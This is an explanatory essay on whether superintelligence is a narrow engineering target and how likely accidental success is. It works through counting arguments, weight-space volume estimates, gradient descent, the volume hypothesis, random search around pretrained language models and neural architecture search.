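# Is superintelligence a narrow engineering target, and how likely is it to be built by accident?

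## What it means to call superintelligence a narrow target

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Leading AI companies are trying to build one. People who study where that effort might lead disagree about how easily it could succeed and whether it could do so by accident. Some think such a small fraction of possible designs would work that ordinary machine learning would almost never find one. Others hold the scaling view, that general learning methods produce highly capable systems when given enough computing power and data, with few special design choices.

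How narrow a target superintelligence is depends partly on how it is defined. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released a statement calling for superintelligence research to stop. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described AI companies' aim as systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, defines superintelligence more strictly, as a system more capable than large organizations of humans. A system that can outdo a whole organization can presumably outdo its best member too, so fewer systems would meet the DeepMind definition.

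In the autumn of 2026, some AI executives also began using "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI. *A Guide to Which AI CEOs Now Say 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) contrasts this use with the older idea of a hypothetical intelligence superior to humanity's. President Donald Trump issued an order that set the terminology for certain federal materials and gave an adviser 60 days to propose a separate definition, according to *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump's Order* (EconoTimes, 2026). The dispute over whether superintelligence is a narrow target concerns the older idea.

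As of December 2026, AI models do research-level mathematics and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. There is no general agreement that any of them is superintelligent. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027.

### Designs and the ways of searching for them

A target is narrow if the working designs make up a tiny fraction of some larger set of options, called the design space. The word "design" can refer to at least four different things.

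The lowest level is weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. The network turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and passes them through many layers to produce an output. Each point in the space of weights is one complete setting of all the weights, of which a large model has billions. The next level is architectures, the fixed layouts of networks (how many layers, what connects to what), which engineers choose before training begins. The third level is training recipes. A recipe covers everything engineers choose for a training run: the architecture, the data, the objective, the optimizer (the rule for changing the weights), the settings and the order of the stages. The highest level is research ideas, the insights that lead to new recipes. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, was once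 an untried idea.

These spaces nest inside one another, and a target can be narrow in one and wide in another. Suppose that almost every sensible training recipe, run at a large enough size, produced a superintelligent system. The right weights would still be a tiny fraction of all weight settings, but they would be easy to find because almost any sensible recipe would lead to them. The claim that "superintelligent designs are rare" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which designs, since it could be a true but unimportant claim about weights or a much more significant one about recipes.

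A search procedure is a method for choosing which designs to try. Random sampling, biological evolution and human research are all examples. The usual procedure for finding a neural network's weights is gradient descent. Training starts from random weights. The network processes some examples from the data, and a formula measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error. The optimizer adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and the cycle repeats many times.

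In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, a model learns to predict what comes next in broad data such as text. Further stages follow, and developers keep adding to them. In the year before the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared, developers trained larger models and also made significant gains with techniques that let a system use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers.

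The success of a procedure like gradient descent depends on the landscape, meaning how performance changes with small changes to a design. The procedure can keep improving a design if there are slightly better designs close to it, and still better ones close to those. If every design but one performs equally badly, small improvements can't lead to the one that works. A related property is fragility, which means that a slight change to a design stops it working.

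### The argument from rarity

The case against accidental success has three premises:

1. Working designs are a tiny fraction of the design space.
2. The search procedure does little to favour them.
3. The number of tries is small.

Therefore, accidental success is unlikely.

The arithmetic behind it is short. Let p be the chance that a single try produces a working design, and suppose that developers make N tries, each independent of the others. One try misses with probability 1 - p, and all of them miss with probability (1 - p)^N. The chance of at least one hit is what remains:

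1 - (1 - p)^N

When Np is much smaller than 1, the chance of at least one hit in N tries is very nearly Np. With p = 10^-10 (one in ten billion) and N = 1,000, that chance is about 10^-7, or one in ten million. Reaching even odds would take roughly seven billion tries.

The disagreement is over what to put into the formula, not the formula itself, and the quantity p is easy to misread. It's the chance of success per try under the search procedure actually in use. It equals the fraction of working designs in the space only if the procedure draws from that space evenly. Suppose that working designs make up one ten-billionth of the space, but the procedure is a billion times likelier to land on one than an even draw would be. Then p is 0.1, and a thousand tries make success all but certain, even though working designs are just as rare as they would be under an even draw. So the conclusion depends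 mostly on the premise about the search procedure, which is the premise people most often leave unstated when they move from "such systems are rare" to "we won't stumble on one".

The premise about the number of tries is weaker than it looks. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. If developers put all of that growth into extra tries of a fixed size, a thousand tries would become ten billion after seven years, and with p = 10^-10 the chance of a hit would rise to about 63 percent. In practice much of the growth goes into making individual runs larger, so this calculation overstates the chance. Still, it suggests that a one-in-ten-billion chance per try would not be reassuring for long. If p were 10^-100, no conceivable growth in computing would make a hit likely.

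What counts as a try also depends on the space. For training recipes, a try is a whole training run, and a thousand may be a reasonable figure for the number of large runs. For weights, a thousand is far too low, because gradient descent produces a new setting at every step.

The formula also assumes that tries are independent, which is a simplification, because developers copy what worked in the last run and change a few things. If a thousand tries all use similar designs from a region where nothing works, they will fail together, so they could offer a much lower chance of success than a thousand independent tries. If each run instead passes on an improvement to the next, later tries could be much more likely to succeed than early ones. Which of these happens depends on how capability varies across possible designs, and the formula doesn't account for that.

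### A tiny fraction of what?

The argument that the system we build will probably lack some property, because most possible systems lack it, is a counting argument. It needs a way of counting, and for design spaces there is usually more than one. A neural network's weights are continuous numbers, so nobody can count their possible settings one by one. A phrase like "a tiny fraction" has no meaning until someone specifies how much each region of the space counts.

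Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, studied the perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks. A perceptron with seven inputs, each either 0 or 1, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 2^7 = 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible rules that assign an output of 0 or 1 to each combination.

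Now consider the dullest of these rules, "always output 0". How rare is it?

If every rule counts equally, the rule that outputs 0 for every input has a share of 1 in 2^128. Now suppose the seven weights are drawn at random, with positive and negative values equally likely. The perceptron outputs 0 for every input when all of its weights are negative, which happens with probability (1/2)^7, or 1 in 128. Both answers are correct, and they differ by a factor of about 10^36 because the first is a fraction of rules and the second is a fraction of weight settings.

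The discrepancy can also run the other way. No perceptron of this kind can compute XOR, the rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If all rules are equally likely, XOR has the same 1-in-2^128 chance as any other, but if weights are drawn at random, its chance is zero. An architecture can make some targets vastly easier to hit than a count of the possibilities suggests, and it can make others impossible to hit.

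Mingard and colleagues proved a more general result about the same network. The number of inputs for which a random perceptron outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127. Few functions output 1 for almost no inputs, while enormously many output 1 for about half of them, so each lopsided function is far more probable on average than each balanced one. This is an inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Valle-Pérez and colleagues had measured a similar bias in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) by drawing up to ten billion random weight settings and counting how often each function turned up. Drawing the weights from different distributions made very little difference in their networks. But the perceptron shows that it matters enormously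 whether one counts weight settings or functions.

A forecast of whether a laboratory will build superintelligence should weight possible programs by how likely the laboratory's search procedure is to produce them. The number of conceivable programs or minds can be made as large as anyone likes, but it has no bearing on what the laboratory will produce unless the laboratory picks among them with equal probability.

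### Rarity and difficulty

Even once the space and the weighting are settled, a target's rarity alone doesn't determine how hard it is to find. In a guessing game, a referee writes down a secret string of 100 bits, each 0 or 1, and a player has to find it. There are 2^100 such strings, about 1.3 × 10^30, and only one is correct. If the player guesses at random and learns nothing along the way, the search takes about 10^30 guesses on average.

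Suppose first that the referee answers each guess only with "right" or "wrong", so a wrong guess rules out only one string. The survey *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) explains that the best strategy is to keep guessing without repeating a string. For strings of n bits, this takes (2^n + 1)/2 guesses on average, or about 6 × 10^29 for 100 bits. This problem is usually called Needle, after the needle in a haystack, and *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) notes that no hill climber or evolutionary algorithm can therefore solve it in less than exponential time.

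Now suppose the referee answers each guess with the number of correct bits. The player submits any string and notes the score, say 53, then flips the first bit and submits again. If the score rises to 54, the player keeps the new bit. If it falls to 52, the player restores the old one. The player repeats this for each remaining bit and finds the string in at most 101 guesses, one opening guess plus up to 100 flips.

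The target is exactly as rare as before: one string in 10^30. Only the feedback has changed.

With better play, the player needs even fewer guesses. Doerr recounts that the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1963 that, for long strings, the player can submit a fairly small batch of purely random guesses, on the order of n/log n, and with high probability work out the secret from the scores alone. So random guessing isn't what makes the right-or-wrong game hopeless. A still more generous referee could give the first bit a value of 1, the second 2, the third 4 and so on, and report the total value of the correct bits. The player could then work out every bit from one score, and would need at most two guesses.

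*Counting arguments and AI*, by the blogger segyges, makes the corresponding reply to counting arguments about machine learning, which is that behaviours resemble one another, so the landscape has structure that a learning method can use. This seems right as a reply to the inference from rarity alone to difficulty, but it doesn't establish how far the structure extends. Suppose a referee counts correct bits for the first 60 positions, but gives credit for the last 40 only when all of them are right together. The player would get the first 60 right in about 60 guesses, then have to search 2^40 possibilities, roughly a trillion, without any feedback to guide the search. Someone could grant that training has made steady progress so far and still suspect that reaching superintelligence would require a search like that. The 100-bit game can't settle whether it would, because the referee can choose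 any scoring rule, so we need evidence about real networks and real research.

### Building a mind and searching for one

A player who already knows the secret string needs only one guess, and engineers usually rely on this kind of knowledge. Bridges are a narrow target because nearly every way of arranging a few thousand tons of steel fails to make one. Builders don't need luck to hit that target, because they can use a theory of loads and materials to go straight to a working arrangement.

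Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of artificial agents, has drawn a similar contrast between building a mind and searching for one. A contributor to *What are some open exposition problems in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, paraphrases him as saying that deep learning is heading towards the search, which "means trouble". The trouble is that someone who finds a thing by searching may have little idea what they have found. The contributor adds that the contrast is one of degree. Traditional software is closer to building, since programmers write each part for a purpose they could explain. Gradient descent on large networks is much closer to searching, because the developers don't know in advance what the trained network will be like and often don't understand it afterwards.

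The argument from rarity applies only to people who search rather than build, and mainly to those whose search has little to guide it. Training a large model involves both building and searching. People choose the recipe, partly from theory and partly from experience of earlier runs, and gradient descent then searches for the weights.

### Three kinds of accident

"By accident" is as loose a phrase as "rare". It covers at least three outcomes, and they call for different evidence.

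A random hit is a success that comes from unguided sampling, such as opening a combination lock by spinning the dials without knowing the code. The equivalent in AI would be to fill a network with random weights, skip training, and find that it is superintelligent. The argument from rarity applies fully to this case, because nothing steers the sampling towards designs that work.

Success without understanding is different from luck. It happens when a guided search works but the people who ran it can't explain why the result works. Bakers raised bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive, by keeping the dough that rose and throwing out the dough that didn't. A laboratory would be in the same position if it trained a superintelligent system by gradient descent and couldn't explain how the system's weights produced its abilities. Its success wouldn't be luck in the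 sense that matters for the formula, because the training procedure would have favoured working designs all along.

An unforeseen success is one the builders thought unlikely, as when a crew drills for water and strikes oil. A company might start a training run to make a somewhat better coding assistant, give it a one percent chance of producing a superintelligent system, and get one. This counts as an accident because the builders assigned that outcome a low probability shortly beforehand, whether or not their estimate was sensible.

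Developers could build superintelligence without understanding it or without expecting it, and either can happen without the other. They might fully expect a run to produce superintelligence and still be unable to explain the result. Or they might understand their methods quite well and misjudge by a factor of ten how far the next run would get. The landscape also affects the two kinds of accident differently. In the game where the referee only says "right" or "wrong", success is very unlikely, but it would come without warning, since the guess before it would have looked no better than the first. In the game with a running score, success is nearly guaranteed and the player can watch it approach. A smooth path to superintelligence would make it easier to reach by a search that nobody understands, and perhaps harder to reach unexpectedly, provided that the builders were tracking the right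 score.

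## How rare good weights are, and how training finds them

Researchers have come closer to measuring rarity in the space of weights than in the other three design spaces. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that randomly drawn weights would behave almost exactly like one particular trained language model, Pythia 31M, which has about 31 million weights and is tiny by current standards. They got about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), or one in a number with 360 million zeros.

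So the first premise of the argument from rarity looks true of weights, since good ones appear to be extremely rare. Yet Pythia 31M's developers didn't need luck to produce it.

### Measuring the region around one network

Weights are continuous, so the chance of drawing one exact setting at random is zero. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measured a region around a trained network's weights, working out how far the weights could move before the network's behaviour changed noticeably.

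Scherlis and Belrose made "noticeably" precise with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the divergence between two models is zero when their probabilities are identical. They set the limit at 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit), averaged over about 11,000 tokens of text. At that limit, the altered network gives a typical token produced by the anchor roughly 1 percent less probability than the anchor does, so the region contains only near-copies of the anchor.

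They then picked a random direction, meaning a particular mix of changes to all 31 million weights at once, and moved away from the anchor until the divergence reached the limit. The distance travelled is the radius in that direction. Many such radii give a rough outline of the region, and the volume follows from them. A disc's area grows with the square of its radius and a ball's volume with the cube. With n weights, volume grows with the nth power:

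volume ∝ average of r^n over all directions

where r is the radius in each direction.

When n is 31 million, a direction whose radius is 1 percent longer than another's contributes about 10^134,000 times as much to this average. Nearly all the volume lies along the flattest directions, where the weights can move furthest before behaviour changes. A random direction almost never points that way, so random sampling tends to underestimate the volume. Similarly, someone who measured a wooden ruler by drilling outwards from its centre at random angles would underestimate its length, because nearly every hole would come out through one of the near faces.

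Scherlis and Belrose corrected for this with the running record that Adam, a common optimizer, keeps during training of how strongly the error responds to each weight. They used that record to favour flatter directions, then divided out the extra influence those directions gained, to keep the average correct. The correction raised the Pythia estimate so much that sampling more random directions would probably never have matched it.

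Finally, Scherlis and Belrose converted the volume into a probability. Training starts from random weights drawn from a known distribution, so they weighted each part of the region by how likely that distribution was to produce it. The weighting also keeps the total finite when some weights have no effect on the output, since the region extends infinitely along those weights.

A chance of 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8) is the chance of guessing about 1.2 billion random bits correctly, since each factor of 10 equals about 3.32 bits. The secret string in the guessing game had only 100 bits. Even with 10^100 independent tries, far more than anyone could ever make, the chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 in 10^359,999,900.

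The true chance may be a good deal higher than this. The method is very unlikely to overstate the volume by much, but it can easily understate it, and Scherlis and Belrose say it's unclear how close they got. Their figure works out to about 39 bits per weight, although developers commonly store a weight in 16 bits. Some of the excess may come from volume the method missed, and some from weights that training pushed far from their starting range, which are very improbable under the starting distribution.

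A bigger limitation is that the figure covers only one neighbourhood around one trained network, when many other networks would do just as well. Some of them compute exactly the same thing. In a layer of 1,000 units, for example, there are about 10^2,568 ways to reorder the units and their connections without changing what the network computes. Counting the reorderings in ten such layers would remove fewer than 26,000 of the figure's 360 million zeros. Networks that predict text equally well but make different predictions could change the figure much more. A second training run from a different random start would probably end outside the first network's neighbourhood, but it would still count as a success. The local-volume method doesn't count those networks, so it can't give the fraction of all weight settings that are as good as Pythia 31M.

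### How gradient descent reaches such rare points

Scherlis and Belrose also applied their method to Pythia at successive stages of its training. The estimated volume fell rapidly at first and then roughly exponentially. As the model improved, its weights became less and less likely to come up in a random draw.

Gradient descent can do this because each step gives it feedback on every weight. The feedback is a slope that shows which way to move that weight, so a network with 31 million weights gets 31 million separate slopes per step. This is closer to the guessing game with a running score than to the one where the referee says only "right" or "wrong".

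A search that only goes downhill can get stuck at a local minimum, a point where every small change makes the error worse, even if much better weights exist elsewhere. *Loss landscapes and understanding deep learning*, a researcher's 2023 blog post, gives a common explanation for why this rarely ruins the training of large networks: almost all points where the slope is zero seem to be saddle points, where the error curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. As a crude illustration, if each of 31 million directions were equally likely to curve up or down, the chance that a given zero-slope point is a minimum would be about 1 in 10^(9.3 million). Real directions aren't independent, and upward curves become more common as the error falls, but with so many directions, at least one usually still leads downhill.

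The shape of the set of good weights also helps training find them. In *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks* (2021), Larsen, Fort and colleagues started from a random point, drew d random directions through weight space, and let the optimizer move only along combinations of those directions. They repeated this for many values of d. As d passed a threshold, the share of runs that reached a given accuracy jumped from about 0 to about 1. The threshold was a small fraction of the number of weights.

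They explained the jump with a theorem from high-dimensional geometry. If D is the total number of weights, a random d-dimensional slice will probably meet the set of good weights once

d + w^2 ≥ D

where w measures how widely the good set spreads out as seen from the starting point. A low threshold for d means that w^2 must be nearly as large as D, so the good set spreads very widely indeed.

A set can be this wide and still have almost no volume. A large sheet of paper hanging in a room takes up almost none of the room's space, so a point chosen at random will almost never lie in it. But a line through that point in a random direction has a fair chance of crossing the paper. Good weights may be rare in much the same way, so that random points miss them but a search that can move has many routes to them.

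Larsen and colleagues trained small image classifiers, with roughly 20,000 to 272,000 weights, on digits, clothing, house numbers and small photographs. The threshold rose as they demanded higher accuracy, so their result doesn't mean that every level of performance is easy to reach. They also found that if they first trained the whole network normally for 4 to 16 steps, it needed fewer directions afterwards to reach high accuracy.

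The second premise of the argument from rarity is therefore false for weights. Gradient descent strongly favours working designs, at least when "working" means fitting the training data.

### Why the weights that training finds also work on new data

Fitting the training data isn't enough to make a system capable, because a large network can usually do so in countless ways, some of which amount to memorizing the answers. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that an image network can fit even randomly shuffled labels, which have no pattern to learn. With correct labels, the same kind of network usually does well on images it has never seen. Something must favour the solutions that generalize, and researchers have argued for years over whether it is gradient descent or the architecture.

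According to the volume hypothesis, trained networks generalize mostly because of their architecture. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) summarizes the hypothesis as the claim that solutions that generalize take up much more of weight space than other solutions that fit the data. If so, almost any procedure that fits the data would be likely to find a solution that generalizes.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) ran an early large test in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* Their group overlaps with the one that studied random perceptrons. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on the same data, each from a different random start, and stopped each copy when it fitted every training example. Then they counted how often each pattern of labels appeared on a separate test set. For comparison, they estimated how often the same patterns would appear if they drew weights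 at random and kept only those that fitted the training data. Drawing enough of those weights directly would have taken too long, so they used Gaussian processes, a mathematical approximation that becomes exact as a network's layers grow infinitely wide.

The two sets of frequencies matched closely. The random-draw probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and gradient descent mostly found the few most probable patterns, which tended to be simple and accurate. Mingard and colleagues concluded that gradient descent acts, to a first approximation, like random sampling from the weights that fit the training data. The tasks were small two-way classifications of images, film reviews and radar signals, and the choice of optimizer and settings still measurably affected the results.

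In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, a 2023 conference paper, Chiang, Ni and colleagues put forward the volume hypothesis under that name and tried random sampling directly. They drew complete sets of weights at random until one labeled every training example correctly. They reported that the resulting networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent. They could run this test only with very little training data. If a network's answers were coin flips, matching 32 yes-or-no labels would take about 4.3 billion draws on average, and every extra label would double that.

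A likely reason for these results is the bias towards simple functions already seen in random perceptrons. Scherlis and Belrose report that Teney and colleagues (2024) found the same bias in other untrained networks. Teney's study involved no learning task, so it can show only which functions random weights favour, not how well a trained network performs.

Peleg and Hein (2024) cast doubt on the guess-and-check result. They repeated the experiment with up to 32 training examples and found that guessed networks generalized worse than trained ones. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues initialized the networks and scaled the error. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified stand-in for a neural network. It proves that in this setting the volume hypothesis fails when the network is wide compared with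 its depth, and holds when it is deep compared with its width. Yang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular simulation and more training data, and found that typical solutions in many models generalized at least as well as trained ones.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or -1. There were too many possible settings to check them all, so they borrowed an algorithm from statistical physics. It flips a few weights at a time and gradually discourages returns to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited often. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the amount of discouragement each one needed shows how many settings produce it. The slowest count took 645 hours.

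The table gives results for their basic network on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). "Random" is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit every training image.

| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
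| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

With 30 images, gradient descent finds much better solutions than a random draw from the ones that fit. With 600, its lead is less than half as large. With a deeper network on the digits, though, the lead grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. The overall trend still suggests that gradient descent and the architecture both contribute, and that the architecture's share grows with the amount of data. Nobody knows whether this continues in networks millions of times larger.

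Even if the volume hypothesis were entirely correct, it wouldn't make a random guess likely to succeed. It concerns which solutions are common among weights that already fit the data, and random sampling can't find weights that fit. If each guess fits with probability p, guess-and-check needs 1/p guesses on average. The bias towards simple functions raises p for simple tasks and lowers it exponentially for complicated ones. The function a superintelligent system computes is unlikely to be simple in the way that "always output 0" is.

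### Random search near a pretrained model

Random guessing has a much better record when it starts from a network that has already learned a lot. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, studied the weights close to those of pretrained language models. Their central quantity is solution density, the probability that a small random change to the weights raises the model's score on a task by at least a chosen margin m:

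density(m) = P[score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m]

Here θ is the model's weights and ε is random noise added to each weight, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in these measurements.

Gan and Isola made 1,000 randomly altered versions of each of several Qwen2.5 models, an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. They scored these versions on mathematical tasks and found that the density of good ones rose steadily with model size. In a separate set of 500 altered versions per model, none from the smallest model matched or beat the original on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while 64 percent from the largest did. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8 percent for the smallest model to 60 percent for the largest.

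"Matched or beat" is an easy test to pass, since a change that has no effect on the score counts. But density also rose with model size when Gan and Isola required a real improvement, such as five percentage points. The altered models were mostly specialists, and a change that helped with one task often hurt another.

Gan and Isola looked for the cause in a smaller experiment. They randomly altered the weights of a simple network whose task was to continue curves such as waves and straight lines. Without pretraining, none of the altered versions continued a straight line well. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, some did. After pretraining only on straight lines, the original network was already nearly perfect, and random changes didn't improve it. Variety in the training data seems to matter here, though they don't claim to know whether the same explanation holds for language models.

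A training method called RandOpt builds on this finding. It makes 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, tests each on 200 examples of a task, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers to each new question by vote. It uses no gradients, and the results from one copy aren't used to improve another.

Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with three standard methods, using the same amount of training computation for each. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning, which uses gradients to make highly rated answers more likely. Evolution strategies (ES) also change weights at random, but they combine the results and repeat the process many times. The table shows accuracy for the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights. MBPP is a set of short programming problems, and in USPTO the model classifies chemical reactions.

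| Method | GSM8K | Countdown | MBPP | USPTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.8% | 10.0% | 69.5% | 38.5% |
| PPO | 83.1% | 35.3% | 76.3% | 44.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% | 32.6% | 77.0% | 49.7% |
| ES | 85.8% | 55.6% | 77.2% | 52.9% |
| RandOpt (50 votes) | 87.1% | 58.4% | 75.9% | 42.3% |
| ES (50 votes) | 87.9% | 61.9% | 76.3% | 39.8% |

Blind guessing does remarkably well here, but the comparison favors it because RandOpt answers each question 50 times and takes a vote, while PPO, GRPO and plain ES answer once. When ES also votes over 50 answers, it beats RandOpt on three of these four tasks.

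Some of the improvement is also superficial. When Gan and Isola broke down RandOpt's gains on GSM8K, more came from fixing the format of answers than from fixing reasoning. For 19.0 percent of the test questions, the original model had reached the right answer but written it in a form that the automatic checker rejected. For another 12.3 percent, the original model had the answer wrong and RandOpt got it right.

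### Whether the experts are really in the weights

Gan and Isola's explanation is that a large pretrained model is surrounded by a thicket of experts, each with slightly different weights. In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains and then obtained most of them without changing any weights (*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*).

Dufour and colleagues first tried altering less and less of the network. Large language models consist of a stack of similar blocks, and changing just one block recovered much of the improvement. They then froze the whole model and altered only its output. Before a model produces its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. They added a fixed random number to each score, so that one version of the model might be slightly more likely to produce "so" and another "therefore". As in RandOpt, they tested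 many versions, kept the best and took a vote among their answers.

For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, this raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 63.3 to 81.3 percent. Altering all the weights gave 74.7 percent with the same number of tries. In a broader comparison with 5,000 tries per method, the two approaches were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better on three of the other six. Even randomly sampling answers from the unaltered model and taking a vote reached 77.7 percent on MATH-500. On weaker models, this sometimes fell well behind, because most of their answers were unreliable and nothing filtered out the bad ones.

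Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to variety, selection and voting. A small change to the weights mostly works by shifting the model's output scores, which would explain why shifting the scores directly has much the same effect. In one test, a linear approximation of that shift reproduced about 90 percent of the changes in the model's choice of token.

This seems a strong objection to the claim that RandOpt's success demonstrates a thicket of experts in weight space. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out such a thicket, since their language experiments stopped at 7 billion weights and Gan and Isola measured the highest densities at 32 billion. The objection also doesn't undermine the practical finding that random search can improve a pretrained model. If anything, it suggests that an even cruder kind of random search can do so, because the frozen network already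 contains most of what the better answers require.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, reached a similar view by a different method in November. They took 18 language models and made 300 versions of each by randomly changing its weights. For each model, they kept the 20 versions that scored best on one set of GSM8K problems, then tested those on a fresh set. For 12 of the 18 models, at least one version still beat the original. But on average only about a fifth of the selected versions beat it, which suggests that many had been lucky on the first set.

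In their account, such an expert arises when a random change switches on an ability the model already has. To test how small a change could switch on an ability, they trained one fixed list of numbers per layer and added it to the network's internal signals, using the same lists for every question. Across 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 percent, matching a standard fine-tuning method with far more adjustable numbers. Such a shared shift accounted for less of what fine-tuning achieved when the task depended on an arbitrary lookup table that no model could have seen before. They also ran the random search on nine kinds of behaviour, such as answering in a given language, and it found experts more often for behaviours that a wide range of shifts could produce.

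The abilities themselves came from pretraining. Gröger and colleagues repeated their test on 15 versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during training. After 9 billion tokens of text, the fixed shift already made the model much better at sorting texts into categories. On science questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until it had been trained on 105 billion tokens. Before that point, the model had little ability on these questions for a shift to bring out, and a random change could hardly have done better.

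When Gan and Isola ran RandOpt on networks without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size they tried. RandOpt also failed on GPT-2, an early language model with about 0.1 billion weights, and began to help substantially in models with around 1.5 billion. The evidence therefore suggests that random search can modestly improve a model that gradient descent has already made capable, but not that it could produce that capability itself.

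Random guessing could plausibly find superintelligence only if earlier training had already brought a model very close to it. Even then, a few thousand guesses might not be enough. RandOpt's gains levelled off as models grew and as the number of guesses increased. Gan and Isola suggest that further gains may require searching outside the neighbourhood of the pretrained weights, where good solutions could be as hard to find by guessing as they were before training.

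## Random search over neural architectures

Random guessing hardly ever produces good weights unless earlier training has already brought the weights close to good ones. Guessing at architectures is more promising, because a good architecture only has to be one that gradient descent can train well, and choosing an architecture takes far fewer decisions than setting millions of weights. But testing each guess takes a lot of compute, because someone usually has to train a network with that architecture to find out whether it is any good.

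### How architecture search works

Engineers have designed most neural architectures by hand, with much trial and error. Neural architecture search automates part of this work. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides it into a search space, a search method and an evaluation method.

The search space is the set of layouts the program may try. There are too many possible layouts for a whole network, so researchers usually let the program design a small block, called a cell, and repeat it to build the network. In one standard space for text models, a cell has eight nodes, each of which applies one of four mathematical functions. If each node can take its input from any one earlier point in the cell, there are 8! × 4^8 possible cells, or about 2.6 billion.

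The search method selects cells from this space. The simplest method is random sampling. Evolutionary methods make small changes to the best cells found so far, and some methods train a second network to generate good ones.

The evaluation method then scores each proposal. The first searches trained every candidate fully, which took thousands of GPU days (one GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day). Later searches used less computation by dropping weak candidates early or having all candidates share one set of weights. Shortcuts like weight sharing reduce the computation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but they predict a candidate's true performance less accurately.

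Architecture search finds a layout worth training, which still has to be trained before it works. Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, looked for layouts that could do a task without any training. They gave every connection in a network the same weight, tried six values of that weight, and kept varying the layouts that did best. One task was to swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it. With a random shared weight, their best layout scored 515 on average, and a standard hand-designed network scored 7. With a separate random weight on each connection, their layout scored only 57. After full training of the weights, their layout scored 932 and the standard network scored 918. A layout can therefore contain a good part of the solution to a small task, but training nearly wiped out the advantage here.

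### The billion-dollar search

An architecture search might, in principle, produce a general intelligence that nobody expected. This possibility came up around the start of 2020, after the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote in *AN 80: Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* that he thought gradual progress in AI was much more likely than a sudden leap. Longtermists give great weight to the far future. In the comments, Shah asked how anyone could find the correct mathematical principles of intelligence by trial and error.

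A reader called Ofer replied that nobody would need to. In Ofer's scenario, a leading laboratory spends $1 billion on one architecture search over a slightly new space of layouts. The search happens to find a complicated architecture, and after a huge amount of training, a model with that architecture turns out to be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Ofer suspected that the first trained model to pass a demanding test of humanlike conversation might already be superintelligent.

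Shah asked why the search would stumble on the right architecture. He thought a sudden leap required a fragile design, one that a slight change would break. A local search, which makes small changes and keeps the ones that help, can't find a fragile design unless it happens to start there, because nothing indicates when it is getting close. If the design isn't fragile, slightly worse versions of it should also work fairly well, and somebody should have found them earlier.

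Ofer thought the scenario could happen without fragility. Performance could rise gradually during the search, with almost-AGI models appearing before the AGI. The rest of the world would still see a leap if no model from before the search had come close. Ofer thought this particularly plausible if nobody had run a search of that size before, or if the search took a very different path from earlier ones, perhaps only because of a different random start.

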